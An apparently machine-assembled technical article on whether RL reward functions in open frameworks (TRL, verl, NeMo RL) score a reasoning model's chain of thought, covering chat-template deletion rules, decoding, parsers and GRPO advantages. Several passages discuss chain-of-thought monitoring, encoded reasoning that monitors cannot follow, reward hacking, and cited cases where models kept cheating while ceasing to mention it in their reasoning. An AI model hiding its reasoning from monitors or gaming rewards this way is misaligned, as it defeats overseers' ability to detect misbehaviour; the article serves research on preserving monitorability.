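# Whether the reward sees the reasoning: think tags, chat templates and scoring code in open reinforcement learning frameworks

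## What the reward sees when a reasoning model is trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called its chain of thought, and the tokens in it (words or pieces of words) are called thinking tokens. The chain of thought usually sits between an opening and a closing think tag, which let software separate it from the answer. Developers strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces many outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

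In whole-response scoring, the scorer (whatever returns the reward) receives the thinking tokens as well as the answer. In answer-only scoring, the thinking is removed first. In open training frameworks such as Hugging Face's TRL, verl (whose source files carry ByteDance's copyright) and NVIDIA's NeMo RL, defaults in the code often determine which method is used, rather than a decision by the training team.

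In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) count it among the few practical tools for overseeing capable AI systems, but stress that it works only while the reasoning stays connected to what the model does. Training can weaken that connection, so anyone who plans to rely on a model's reasoning needs to know which parts of the output the reward depended on.

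### The path of one rollout

A rollout is one complete output sampled from the model during RL training. It starts from a prompt, typically stored as a list of messages, each with a role and content. A chat template, a small program shipped with the tokenizer, turns that list into a single text, which the tokenizer converts into token numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a simpler template, a fixed paragraph describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, with instructions to put the reasoning inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags. Many chat templates also have rules for deleting old thinking, which matter later in the path.

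The model then samples tokens one at a time until it stops or reaches a limit. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs per question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each, raised to 65,536 late in training. At this stage the thinking is just the first part of a single sequence of numbers.

Most scorers need text, so the framework decodes the token IDs back into a string. In verl, the simplest reward manager, labeled "naive" in the code, returns the reward model's score if there already is one. Otherwise it removes the padding, decodes the response without special tokens (vocabulary entries marked as control text), and passes the whole string to a scoring function, along with the reference answer and the dataset name. It doesn't check where the thinking ends, so the scoring function receives the thinking too and must remove it if it is to score only the answer. The think tags may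 already be missing from the string if the tokenizer counts them as special tokens.

Some pipelines parse the model's output into the fields of a message. The answer goes into the content field, and the reasoning may go into a separate field. When the model has tools to call, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source file of TRL's trainer, attaches a response schema to any tokenizer that lacks one. The schema describes how to split the output. If it gives reasoning its own field, a scorer that reads only the content field will score only the answer, even if the scorer's code hasn't changed.

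The trainer then calls the scorer. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, a custom reward function in TRL receives the prompts, the completions (the generated outputs, as plain strings or structured messages depending on the dataset), the token IDs of those completions, and any extra columns in the dataset. It returns one number per completion. The token IDs still include every thinking token, regardless of how the text has been processed.

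Training then uses the reward to update the model's weights. The reward manager in verl writes the reward at the position of the last response token and leaves zeros everywhere else. The next calculation spreads it over the whole rollout, so earlier tokens get credit too.

### What can act as a scorer

The simplest scorer is a rule-based function, which is ordinary code that checks the model's output. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and compared it with the known solution. For programming, it used a compiler to run the output against test cases. A separate format reward, given equal weight, checked that the reasoning was inside the think tags. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural scorers for these reasoning tasks because it had found such scorers vulnerable to reward hacking at scale, where the model learns to produce outputs that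 score well without being good.

A reward model is a trained network that takes a conversation as input and outputs one number. In TRL, a user can specify one by name, as a string, and the trainer loads it as a classifier with a single output. The trainer also loads that model's tokenizer unless the user supplies another, as Hugging Face's source file shows. It may therefore format the conversation with a second chat template that has different rules about thinking from the first.

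An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an output in text, and code then extracts a score from that text. TRL's trainer accepts a model name, a loaded classifier or a Python function, so a judge has to be supplied as a function, and whoever writes that function decides what goes into the judge's prompt. DeepSeek-AI used a judge indirectly, to label data for a helpfulness reward model. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, then kept the pairs with a clear enough difference and trained the reward model on the 66,000 that remained.

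All three kinds can work with or without the thinking, and one recipe can do both. For general queries, DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning, with a second reward model trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled safe or unsafe. Each query belonged to either the helpfulness or the harmlessness dataset, so in the same stage of training, the content of the thinking affected the reward on some prompts and had no direct effect on it for others. Both scores came from reward models, so saying that a recipe used a reward model doesn't establish whether the reasoning was scored.

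### How the reward reaches the thinking tokens

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and all three frameworks named above implement it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a way to judge each output against its siblings. The model answers one question several times, the scorer rates every attempt, and each attempt *i* receives an advantage:

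    advantage(i) = (reward(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

With one reward per output, every token in that output receives the same advantage. Stripped to its core, the update for one output is then:

    average over tokens t of:  advantage(i) × ∇ log π(token t | question, earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability the model gives to a token in its context, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. A positive advantage makes each token more likely in its context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full objective also clips large changes and can include a KL penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. TRL leaves this penalty off by default. Frameworks also differ in how they average over tokens.

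The sum runs over every generated token. In verl, the code computes one advantage per rollout and multiplies it by a response mask, which has ones for generated tokens and zeros for padding. The mask is the same for generated tokens before and after the closing think tag. The update uses the original token IDs rather than the string sent to the scorer, so it still includes any reasoning that was removed before scoring.

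The choice of scorer can affect training when two rollouts for one question have the same answer but different thinking. In an invented example, a judge that reads the whole response gives two such rollouts 0.9 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean of 0.7 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.2 gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training then makes the first rollout's thinking more likely and the second's less likely. It also makes the shared answer more likely after the first rollout's thinking and less likely after the second's, but these two changes work against each other, so most of the effect is on the thinking.

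An answer-only judge scoring the same two rollouts receives identical text for both and, if it is consistent, gives each 0.7. Both rewards equal the mean, so both advantages are 0 and the reward doesn't favor either way of thinking. (The formula would otherwise divide zero by zero here, so verl adds a millionth to the standard deviation, and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* skips the division for such samples.)

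The ±1 figure is based on the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. PyTorch, which verl is built on, divides by one less than that number by default, which gives advantages of about ±0.71. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, notes that the estimate depends on this convention and on the group size. TRL also lets users skip dividing by the standard deviation, which would leave advantages of ±0.2.

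That division also magnifies small differences in score. If the whole-response judge had given 0.71 and 0.69, the advantages would still have been +1 and −1, because in a group of two the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap. In larger groups where all the answers are equally good, the division similarly stretches any small score differences caused by the thinking to the usual spread. A judge whose scores depend only slightly on the reasoning can therefore still influence it at full strength, especially on easy questions, where the answers don't differ in quality. An answer-only judge with random noise in its grades also produces non-zero advantages, but these have no consistent direction and should average out.

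Training still affects thinking that is hidden from the judge. If the two answers in the example differed and the answer-only judge gave them 0.9 and 0.5, the advantages would again be +1 and −1, and each would weight the update for every thinking token in its rollout. Reasoning that came before the better answer would become more likely whether it was sound, irrelevant or dishonest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning changed during training even though its rewards covered only correctness and tag format. DeepSeek-AI saw the responses lengthen steadily and the word "wait" suddenly become more common in the model's reflections.

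To keep an objective from training the thinking, developers have to take the separate step of masking the thinking tokens out of the gradient. Anwar and colleagues do something similar to make reasoning more informative. Their method applies one part of the objective only to the thinking tokens and the other only to the output. Masking the thinking under an ordinary correctness reward would defeat the purpose for most teams, who are training the model to reason better.

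### Three routes of pressure

Chain-of-thought optimisation pressure is any influence the reward has on which thinking tokens the model learns to write. By this definition, scoring only the answer also creates some pressure, so the useful question about a training run is how the reward influences the thinking tokens.

The reward affects the reasoning most directly when a scorer reads it, as the harmlessness model in DeepSeek-R1 does. DeepSeek-AI also added a language-consistency reward because the model mixed languages. It measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, and this was added to the total reward. The team accepted a slight loss of performance in return for readable reasoning. A developer might also put a monitor's verdict into the reward, perhaps to make the reasoning fit to show to users. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety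 Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, treats this as the most straightforward way to end up with encoded reasoning, which a monitor can no longer follow, and cites experiments in which models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it.

Penalties on length or format can be computed without reading the content. The first sample reward function in Hugging Face's documentation counts tokens and rewards longer outputs, and a minus sign would turn it into a length penalty. Since the count includes the thinking, a team could strip the reasoning from its judge's input and still influence the reasoning through a length term elsewhere in the same configuration. Anwar and colleagues tested a length penalty tied to correct answers by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with it. Another model rated how complete and how legible the reasoning was on a scale of 0 to 4. The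 combined score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. The drops are modest and rely on a single LLM judge, but the scores on two other benchmarks also fell at both checkpoints.

Format rewards seem milder, since a check for think tags doesn't constrain the text between them. But they do train the model to mark where its thinking ends, and any later code that cuts the output at the closing tag depends on the model having learned to write that tag.

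Spillover is a change in the thinking that comes from rewarding or penalising only the answer. Schulz follows Marks and colleagues in dividing it into two mechanisms. In conditional spillover, a penalty on some content in the answer also reduces it in the thinking, because the two tend to occur together. Under GRPO, for example, if rollouts that admit to cheating in the answer also discuss cheating beforehand, the negative advantage applies to both passages. Parametric spillover comes from shared weights, since the network that learns to avoid a subject in its answers also writes the thinking. Masking the thinking tokens would stop the first mechanism but not, on this account, the second. For that, Schulz mentions the more drastic remedy of using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. He cites a case in which penalising any mention of cheating in the output suppressed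 the subject in the reasoning while the cheating continued. He leaves open whether such indirect pressure could drive a model to encode its reasoning.

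## How chat templates keep or delete thinking tokens

Developers write chat templates in Jinja, a language for generating text from structured data. A training framework may run a template several times on one conversation, to build the first prompt, to rebuild the context before a later turn, and in some cases to build the text passed to a scorer. The rules for deleting old thinking suit chat, where the conversation continues after each answer, but they also apply when a trainer formats a finished rollout for scoring.

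### The Qwen3 rule, step by step

Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Its chat template first searches backwards through the messages for the last real user query and stores that query's position in `last_query_index`. Qwen's *核心概念* (its "core concepts" page) explains that Qwen3 treats tool results as special user messages, so the template skips them in this search. Otherwise, every tool result would count as the start of a new turn.

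The template then goes forward through the list and writes out each message. For an assistant message, it needs the thinking and the answer separately. If the message has a reasoning field, `reasoning_content`, the template takes the thinking from there. Otherwise it splits the content at the closing think tag and treats the text before the tag as thinking and the text after it as the answer. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* reproduces the lines that decide what happens next. In plain words they amount to this:

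    if the message comes after last_query_index:
        if it is the last message, or its thinking is not empty:
            write a think block, then the answer
        else:
            write the answer only
    else:
        write the answer only

The template deletes thinking from before the last user query and keeps thinking from after it in every assistant message, however many tool calls the model makes.

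Because of the inner condition, the template writes an empty think block when the last message has no thinking. In a discussion on Qwen's repository for Qwen3-8B, a contributor posted the token IDs for a conversation with two short replies, both without thinking. The first reply is bare text, but the second, "I'm good", has four extra tokens in front of it, which are the opening think tag (151667), the closing think tag (151668) and a double line break after each.

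An empty think block in a scorer's input can therefore mean either that the model answered without thinking or that an earlier step removed the thinking and the template then added the empty block. Anyone checking whether the scorer reads the reasoning has to look for text between the think tags, not just for the tags themselves.

The template can also misclassify or delete text when the output is malformed. A rollout that hits the length limit in the middle of its thinking has no closing tag, so the template treats the whole text as the answer. If this is the last message, the formatted text has an empty think block followed by the unfinished reasoning. If it is in an earlier turn, the template keeps the unfinished reasoning but deletes the finished reasoning in the turns around it. If the output has two closing tags, the template takes the thinking from before the first tag and the answer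 from after the last one, and deletes whatever lies between them, even in the final message. The version of this template that Hugging Face supplies for training splits the text only if it has both an opening and a closing tag, because a model sometimes writes only one.

If the list has no user query, the template deletes all the thinking. The variable starts out at the position of the last message, so no message can come after it. This would happen in a script that formats a completion without its prompt. Later Qwen templates stop with an error instead. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), a post introducing a library that replaces chat templates in RL, mentions such an error from templates in the style of Qwen3.5.

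### The 2 + 2 conversation

verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* formats one conversation under two rules, that of Qwen3 and that of QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the same developer. After a system message, the user asks what 2 + 2 is. The assistant thinks briefly and answers 4. The user then writes "Explain why." The assistant thinks again and calls a search tool, which returns a sentence about addition being a basic arithmetic operation. The assistant thinks once more and gives that sentence as its explanation.

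The template numbers these seven messages from zero, so "Explain why" is at position 3, which is the final value of `last_query_index`. The three assistant messages are at positions 2, 4 and 6.

| Thinking passage | Position | Under QwQ-32B | Under Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer "2 + 2 = 4" | 2 | Deleted | Deleted |
| Before the search call | 4 | Deleted | Kept |
| Before the final explanation | 6 | Kept | Kept |

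QwQ's template keeps the thinking in the last assistant message and deletes the rest, regardless of where the user's messages fall. The two rules differ only in how they treat the thinking before the search call, where the model plans its action. A reward model reading the QwQ version would receive a tool call with no stated reason, followed by remarks about the result. If two rollouts make the same call and end with the same final message, but the model planned something improper beforehand in only one of them, the scorer's input is still identical for both. According to verl's documentation, QwQ's template had a bug when the page was written, and users should use a corrected revision, so the outcome also depends on which copy of the file a team downloaded.

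The result also depends on when the code formats the conversation. Right after the search call, the message containing that call is still the last one, so both templates keep its thinking. QwQ's template deletes that thinking once the final explanation is added, while Qwen3's keeps it until the user writes again. If the user then writes "Thanks", `last_query_index` moves to that new message and Qwen3's template deletes all three thinking passages.

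A script for an LLM judge could remove the thinking by accident. If the script adds its grading instructions to the end of the conversation as another user message, then formats the whole conversation with Qwen3's template, the instructions become the last user query, and the judge grades every rollout without seeing its thinking. A script that pastes the transcript into a single new message avoids this, because the template doesn't treat the transcript as separate turns.

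### What the rule does to a single-turn rollout

Qwen3's template strips reasoning only from assistant messages that come before the last user query. In the most common kind of RL run, a rollout has one user message followed by one assistant message, so the template keeps the reasoning in the reward model's input. The same is true of a rollout with twenty tool calls, as long as no new user message comes in between. If a scorer that uses this template still receives only the answer, something other than the deletion rule removed the thinking, perhaps a parser that moved it into a field that later code ignored.

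Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains open models, calls Qwen3.5's behaviour "interleaved", meaning that the template removes thinking from earlier user turns but keeps all thinking since the last real user query. Fireworks warns users in its documentation that this doesn't mean only the final assistant message keeps its thinking, which would be QwQ's rule. The alternative is "preserved", where the template keeps thinking from all turns.

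The deletion rule also doesn't affect scorers whose input doesn't pass through the template, such as those called by verl's naive reward manager. The rule can matter when code rebuilds the scorer's input from a list of messages, though that code may use the reward model's template rather than that of the model being trained. When rollouts use tools, TRL replaces Qwen3's template with a version that always writes the think block.

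The `enable_thinking` switch controls whether the model produces new thinking. People also confuse it with deletion, but it doesn't affect thinking in past messages. It is on by default in Qwen3, according to Qwen's model card. When a user turns it off, the template puts an empty think block at the start of the reply, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows, and the model continues with the answer. The empty block is part of the prompt, so it won't be in the response that the framework decodes for the scorer.

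QwQ's chat template always starts the reply with the opening think tag, so the model's own output begins inside the thinking and normally contains only the closing tag. The templates for GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 do the same by default. Code that looks for a matching pair of tags in the decoded response will therefore not find one.

### Other model families

The chat templates for Z.ai's GLM models started out close to Qwen3's. GLM-4.6's template finds the last user message, keeps the thinking after it and deletes the thinking before it. It leaves an empty think block in place of deleted thinking and adds one to messages that never had any thinking. GLM-5 adds a switch called `clear_thinking`. If a user sets it to false, the template keeps the thinking from every turn. If the user sets it to true or leaves it out, the template deletes old thinking and leaves a lone closing tag in its place. According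 to Fireworks AI, GLM 5.1 and 5.2 also delete old thinking by default, while GLM 5.3's template sets `clear_thinking` to false and so keeps all thinking. A team that moved from 5.2 to 5.3 without changing its configuration would start seeing old thinking in its formatted conversations.

Qwen went through a similar change. Qwen3.5 has no supported switch for keeping old thinking. Qwen3.6 introduced one, `preserve_thinking`, which is off by default, and Qwen3.8 27B keeps old thinking by default.

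Setting `clear_thinking` to true deletes old thinking, while setting `preserve_thinking` to true keeps it. A Jinja template normally ignores settings it doesn't use, so if a team switched from Qwen3.6 to GLM-5 and left `preserve_thinking` in its configuration, GLM-5's template would delete old thinking by default, with no error message. Fireworks AI guards against this on its platform by having users choose between the two modes by name and failing a training job at the start if the model doesn't support the chosen mode.

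OpenAI's gpt-oss models put their thinking in an analysis channel and their answer in a final channel, instead of using think tags. While the model is still calling tools, the template keeps the analysis that led to each call. It drops that analysis once a later assistant message gives a final answer. The analysis before the final answer stays only if the conversation ends there and the code isn't opening a new reply, which is usually the case when a scorer reads a finished rollout. So in the 2 + 2 example, a finished rollout loses the thinking before the search call and keeps the thinking before the final explanation, as with QwQ. The two differ in the middle of a long tool loop, where gpt-oss keeps the thinking from all the calls so far and QwQ keeps only the latest.

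The chat template for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 keeps thinking only in messages after the last assistant message that doesn't call a tool, and replaces all other thinking with an empty block. This works well during a tool loop, when the latest messages are all calls and results. But a finished rollout normally ends with an answer that calls no tool. Read literally, the rule removes all thinking from such a rollout when a script formats it, including the thinking in the final message, unless `preserve_thinking` is on. Fireworks AI describes its own interleaved mode for this model as using the last user query as the boundary. It advises users to set the mode explicitly because the model's original renderer doesn't fully match that description.

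Fireworks AI reports that DeepSeek V4 keeps all thinking if the conversation declares any tools, and otherwise deletes thinking from earlier user turns. Users have no setting to change this. Adding a tool definition to a conversation without tools would therefore keep the earlier reasoning in the formatted text, even if the model never used the tool.

Sources conflict on which thinking tokens the chat templates for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models (Nano, Super and Ultra) delete. Nano's template file has a setting, `truncate_history_thinking`, that is true by default and empties the think block in every assistant message before the last user message. In *feat(nemotron3): add Nemotron-3 Ultra chat-template variant*, a code contribution to a rendering library, hallerite (2026) describes the same rule but presents it as new in Ultra. According to hallerite, Nano and Super use a narrower rule that preserves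 thinking only in the last plain assistant message. Nano's template file is the better evidence, though template files get revised.

The default also varies. The *nemotron 3 nano* page for LM Studio, an application for running models locally, lists the option to truncate thinking history as false. Two people could therefore truthfully report using Nemotron 3 Nano with default settings even though only one had old reasoning in the context.

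DeepSeek-R1's template needs to be checked by hand. Qwen3's template splits the message at the closing tag, and a later line puts the thinking back if the message is recent enough. R1's original template appears to have the split but not the later line, so it would delete thinking even from the final message. If so, a single-turn rollout formatted with R1's template reaches the scorer as an answer alone, while the same script with Qwen3's template would deliver the full reasoning. Later copies of R1's template may behave differently. For example, erichartford proposed in *Update tokenizer_config.json* to give R1 the `enable_thinking` switch from Qwen3. That change would affect only new replies, but it shows that a template can change while the model's weights stay the same.

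Some chat templates don't come from the model's developer. *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* offers two replacements for the official file that keep most of it but change how it handles tool calls and past messages. Official templates can also differ within a model family. Hugging Face notes that the Instruct-2507 variants of Qwen3 have a simpler template that doesn't check for thinking. That template would keep any think block in the message text as ordinary content, in every turn.

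The table below shows what happens to the thinking in a finished rollout when a script formats it with default settings. "Earlier turns" are those before the last user message. The "current tool loop" is every assistant message after that message except the final one.

| Model | Earlier turns | Current tool loop | Final message | Switch and default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Deleted | Deleted | Kept | None |
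| Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | None |
| Qwen3.6 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | `preserve_thinking`, false |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Kept | Kept | Kept | `preserve_thinking`, true |
| GLM-4.6 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | None |
| GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2 | Deleted | Kept | Kept | `clear_thinking`, true or unset |
| GLM-5.3 | Kept | Kept | Kept | `clear_thinking`, false |
| gpt-oss | Deleted | Deleted | Kept | None |
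| Nemotron 3 Nano | Deleted | Kept | Kept | `truncate_history_thinking`, true (false in LM Studio) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Deleted | Deleted, on a literal reading | Deleted, on a literal reading | `preserve_thinking`, false |
| DeepSeek V4 without tools | Deleted | Not applicable | Kept | None |
| DeepSeek V4 with tools | Kept | Kept | Kept | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Appears deleted | Unclear | Appears deleted | None |

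For a single-turn rollout without tools, only the "final message" column matters, and it is the same for most model families. The templates differ more once a rollout includes tool calls. Scorers using QwQ's and Qwen3's templates would both take some of the reasoning in such a rollout into account, but the one using QwQ's would score only the last stretch of reasoning.

### Why developers delete old thinking

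The most obvious reason to delete thinking is its length. A model can only read a limited number of tokens at once, and thinking takes up a lot of them. Qwen gives a maximum of 38,912 tokens for one Qwen3 reply in thinking mode, and a context of up to 131,072 tokens for the models that support the longer setting. That context has room for only three replies of maximum length. Prime Intellect also gives this reason, calling deletion a sensible default at the time for avoiding overflows.

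Qwen's documentation says that the thinking block belongs only in the final round, except during multi-step tool calls, but gives no reason. Hugging Face's April 2025 post suggests some reasons, based on its own interpretation of the template rather than the developer's explanation. It suggests that deleting old thinking saves tokens and keeps outdated reasoning from affecting a new task, while keeping it during a tool loop lets the model continue with a plan it has already made. If this interpretation is right, QwQ discarded its reasoning too early, because the model had to interpret each tool result without the reasoning that led to the call.

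Caching is a reason to keep old thinking. An inference server can store its computation for one request and reuse it when the next request begins with the same tokens. If the template deletes thinking from an early message, the tokens no longer match and the server has to recompute everything from that point on. *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, a community replacement for the official file, strips old reasoning by default to save context in windows of 200,000 tokens or more, but recommends keeping it on servers where matching the cached text matters. The newer defaults in GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 fit a shift towards long tool-using sessions, where caching is more useful. Moonshot AI's coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, always keeps its thinking.

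These reasons concern the cost of running a model and the quality of its next reply, not what a reward should depend on. Prime Intellect objects to stripping thinking tokens in RL because the model generated them, so a trainer that rebuilds the conversation without them uses a different history from the one that occurred. Prime Intellect's library can deliberately depart from the official template and keep the tokens.

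Qwen's maintainers have been reluctant to build training decisions into the template. The contributor who posted the token IDs had proposed marking the tokens the assistant wrote so that trainers could easily find them. The maintainers declined, replying that the choice of which tokens to train on, such as whether to mask the thinking block, depends on each project's goals and belongs in the data processing or the training framework. They also worried that other software couldn't read the extra markers. This is reasonable for a file that every user of the model shares, but a team that formats its scorer's input with the shipped template also adopts the template's rule for handling reasoning, which was written for conversation.

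## How generated tokens become the text that is scored

When a scorer's input doesn't pass through a chat template, details of the tokenizer, the parser and the prompt determine whether the scorer can separate the thinking from the answer.

### Decoding and special tokens

A flag in the tokenizer's files marks which vocabulary entries are special tokens. Both verl's naive reward manager and the default path in Hugging Face's trainer decode with `skip_special_tokens=True`, which drops every flagged token. This removes end-of-turn markers before a function compares the answer with a reference. It also removes the think tags if the tokenizer flags them, but the words between the tags remain because they are ordinary text.

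The table shows what happens to a normal output, with one think block followed by an answer.

| Step | If the tags are ordinary tokens | If the tags are special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded text | Opening tag, thinking, closing tag, answer | Thinking, answer |
| Filter that cuts at the closing tag and passes on text without one | Answer | Thinking and answer |
| Filter that returns nothing if there is no closing tag | Answer | Empty string |
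| Check that both tags are present | Passes | Fails |

A team would soon notice an empty string, because every reward would be wrong. The lenient filter is more dangerous because it runs without errors and the rewards look plausible, but the team believes it is scoring only the answer when it is scoring the whole response.

The quickest check is to decode one finished rollout twice, with and without skipping special tokens, and look for the closing think tag in both strings. Qwen3's think tags are probably ordinary tokens, since having its own token ID doesn't make a tag special. Hugging Face's training version of the Qwen3 template checks for both tags in the message text, and in TRL's default path they would be there only if decoding had kept them.

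In the output of the gpt-oss models, control markers surround the channel names. If the tokenizer flags these markers as special, as is usual, plain decoding removes them but keeps the channel names. The reasoning then begins with the word "analysis", and "assistantfinal" appears just before the answer. A filter written for think tags would find none and leave all the reasoning in the text.

Working with token IDs avoids the problem. A custom reward function in TRL can find the closing tag's ID among the token IDs it receives and decode only what follows. The naive manager in verl doesn't pass the IDs to its scoring function, but if the user asks, it prints the first few decoded responses to the console exactly as it scores them.

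The length of the string can also affect the reward. The manager in verl scores outputs one at a time, and a long, repetitive output can make a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) run for so long that training stalls. Users can set a time limit, which is off by default, and any output that takes longer to score gets a reward of 0. Thinking often makes up most of the string, so this limit could penalise long thinking even when the scoring function searches only for the final answer.

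### When TRL parses the output into fields

In October 2025, qgallouedec (2025) opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to let models call tools during GRPO training in TRL. Until then, the trainer decoded each finished output once, just before scoring. According to qgallouedec, this approach can't reliably parse text with several turns, so the new code parses the output after each turn.

In the trainer code from about April 2026, parsing replaces plain decoding if four conditions hold:

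- The prompts are lists of messages rather than plain strings.
- The installed version of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, is 5.0.0 or later.
- The trainer is using a plain tokenizer, not the kind of processor that also handles images.
- The tokenizer has a response schema.

Otherwise, for prompts made of messages, the trainer decodes without special tokens and puts everything in the message's content field.

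Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* explains how a schema works, using the one for SmolLM. If the output starts with a complete think block, the schema's regular expression captures the text inside it in a field called `thinking`. The text after the block, up to the end-of-turn marker, goes into `content`. The example keeps special tokens when decoding the output, so a schema can separate the thinking even when the tokenizer flags the tags as special.

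When a user supplies tools and the tokenizer has no schema, TRL adds one. Hugging Face's published examples for Qwen3 contain tool calls but no thinking, so they don't show where the thinking goes. It probably goes into its own field, as with SmolLM, since Qwen3's chat template checks for a separate reasoning field before it searches the content. Printing the field names of one parsed completion would show whether it does in any installed version.

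If adding tools does remove the thinking from the content field, it can change the reward for the same output. The sample function in the pull request checks whether the correct number appears anywhere in the content of the last message. Suppose the model is given one of its questions, 3 multiplied by 4, and thinks "3 times 4 is 12" but answers 14. Without tools, the content includes the thinking, so the function finds "12" and the reward is 1. With tools, the content is only the wrong answer, so the reward is 0, even if the model never called a tool.

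A run without tools can also end up with parsing, because the trainer only checks whether the tokenizer has a schema. *Response Parsing* notes that saving a tokenizer also saves its schema. If a team trains with tools, saves the checkpoint with its tokenizer and starts a second stage without tools from that checkpoint, the second stage would parse its outputs too. If the second stage used the original tokenizer instead, it would use plain decoding.

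A model's developer can also add the schema. When qgallouedec wrote the pull request, few or no model repositories included one. A list of changes to Google's Gemma 4 repository, collected by Palo Alto Networks, shows a later update to a response schema and, in July 2026, the addition of an entry named `response_template`. The April trainer code checks only for `response_schema`, so whether parsing happens for a tokenizer with only the newer entry depends on whether the installed libraries connect the two. Upgrading Transformers from version 4 to 5 could also switch on parsing for a tokenizer that already had a schema.

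For most other model families, the trainer stopped with an error. According to TRL's *chat template utils*, a third-party copy of the documentation, the function that adds schemas recognised only the templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. In the original pull request, the function compared a template's entire text with a stored copy. A team using an edited Qwen3 template would therefore have had to write its own schema and decide where that schema put the thinking.

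### When a schema doesn't separate the thinking

Parsing can also fail on individual rollouts. According to Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, when the parser can't handle an output, such as one with a malformed tool call, TRL decodes it as plain text. This puts any thinking back into the content. So in a group of eight attempts at one question, the scorer might receive only the answer for seven, but both the thinking and the answer for the one with the malformed call. GRPO compares the rewards as if all eight had been scored the same way. With the sample function from the pull request, the malformed attempt could receive full reward for a number that appears only in its thinking.

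An output that hits the length limit in the middle of its thinking has no closing tag. SmolLM's regular expression then finds no complete think block and puts all the unfinished reasoning into `content`, so the scorer receives it. The gpt-oss schema looks for the analysis and final passages separately, and it accepts an analysis passage only if an end marker follows it. An output cut off during its analysis matches neither pattern, so the parsed message gives the scorer neither thinking nor an answer.

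TRL's logs don't show which text the reward function received. The trainer fills its table of completions by decoding the token IDs a second time, without special tokens, so the table includes the thinking even when the reward function received only the answer. A researcher who relied on the table in that case would wrongly conclude that the thinking was scored too. A reward function can record the exact text it scored through the trainer's `log_extra` callback, which adds columns to the same table.

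It is unclear how much of this applies to current releases. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* for TRL 1.7.1 no longer lists the functions that add a schema and parse a response. The parsing code may have changed, or Hugging Face may just have stopped documenting these functions for users. Version 1.3 certainly still had schemas, since qgallouedec's *TRL v1.3 ships day-one training support for Qwen 3.6* lists schema support for that family's tool calls among the new features. A description of a run should therefore give both the TRL and Transformers versions.

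### Reasoning parsers in inference servers

An inference server runs the model and returns its outputs to other programs. In TRL's own generation code, the trainer sends token IDs to vLLM, a widely used server, and gets token IDs back, so any splitting of text into fields happens in the trainer. Other training code requests a chat message from the server, which may separate the thinking from the answer before returning it.

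In vLLM, this depends on the command that launches the server. According to *How to get thinking content in qwen3.5 thinking*, an answer on vLLM's forum, the `--reasoning-parser qwen3` flag puts the reasoning in one field and the final answer in `content`. Without a parser, the reasoning should stay in `content` with the answer. Because the flag is part of the launch command, it may not appear in the training configuration. Some servers let the client choose for each request. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser* gives an example in which the client sets `separate_reasoning` to true.

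The name of the reasoning field also varies. The schemas for SmolLM and gpt-oss use `thinking`, LightLLM uses `reasoning_content`, and vLLM used `reasoning_content` before changing it to `reasoning`. A judge script might rebuild the whole response by joining `reasoning_content` to `content`, treating a missing field as empty. After a vLLM upgrade, that script would send the judge only the answer and raise no error. The reasoning can also be lost when a script formats a returned message with Qwen3's template, which reads `reasoning_content`. Unless something renames the field first, the template writes an empty think block in the last message.

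Parsers also differ in where they end the reasoning. Qwen3.5 sometimes writes a tool call inside its think block without closing the block first. A later version of vLLM's *qwen3 reasoning parser* treats the start of a tool call as the end of the reasoning, as does a newer vLLM parser that handles reasoning and tool calls together. This matters because some servers separate reasoning before they look for tool calls, as NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* describes for its own system. If such a server used a parser that waits for a closing tag, the call could end up in the reasoning field, and the server might never pass it to the tool. The scorer would then receive a rollout that appears to contain no tool call, although its token IDs contain a complete one.

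Sometimes the parser puts all the text in the reasoning field and leaves the content empty. In *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a user on the same forum asked a 4-billion-parameter model a question with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The reply's content was `None`, and its reasoning began with the heading "Thinking Process". Changing the token limit didn't help. If this happened in an RL run, a function that reads only the content would crash or give no credit, even if the model had worked out the right answer in its reasoning.

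### ThinkParser and text without tags

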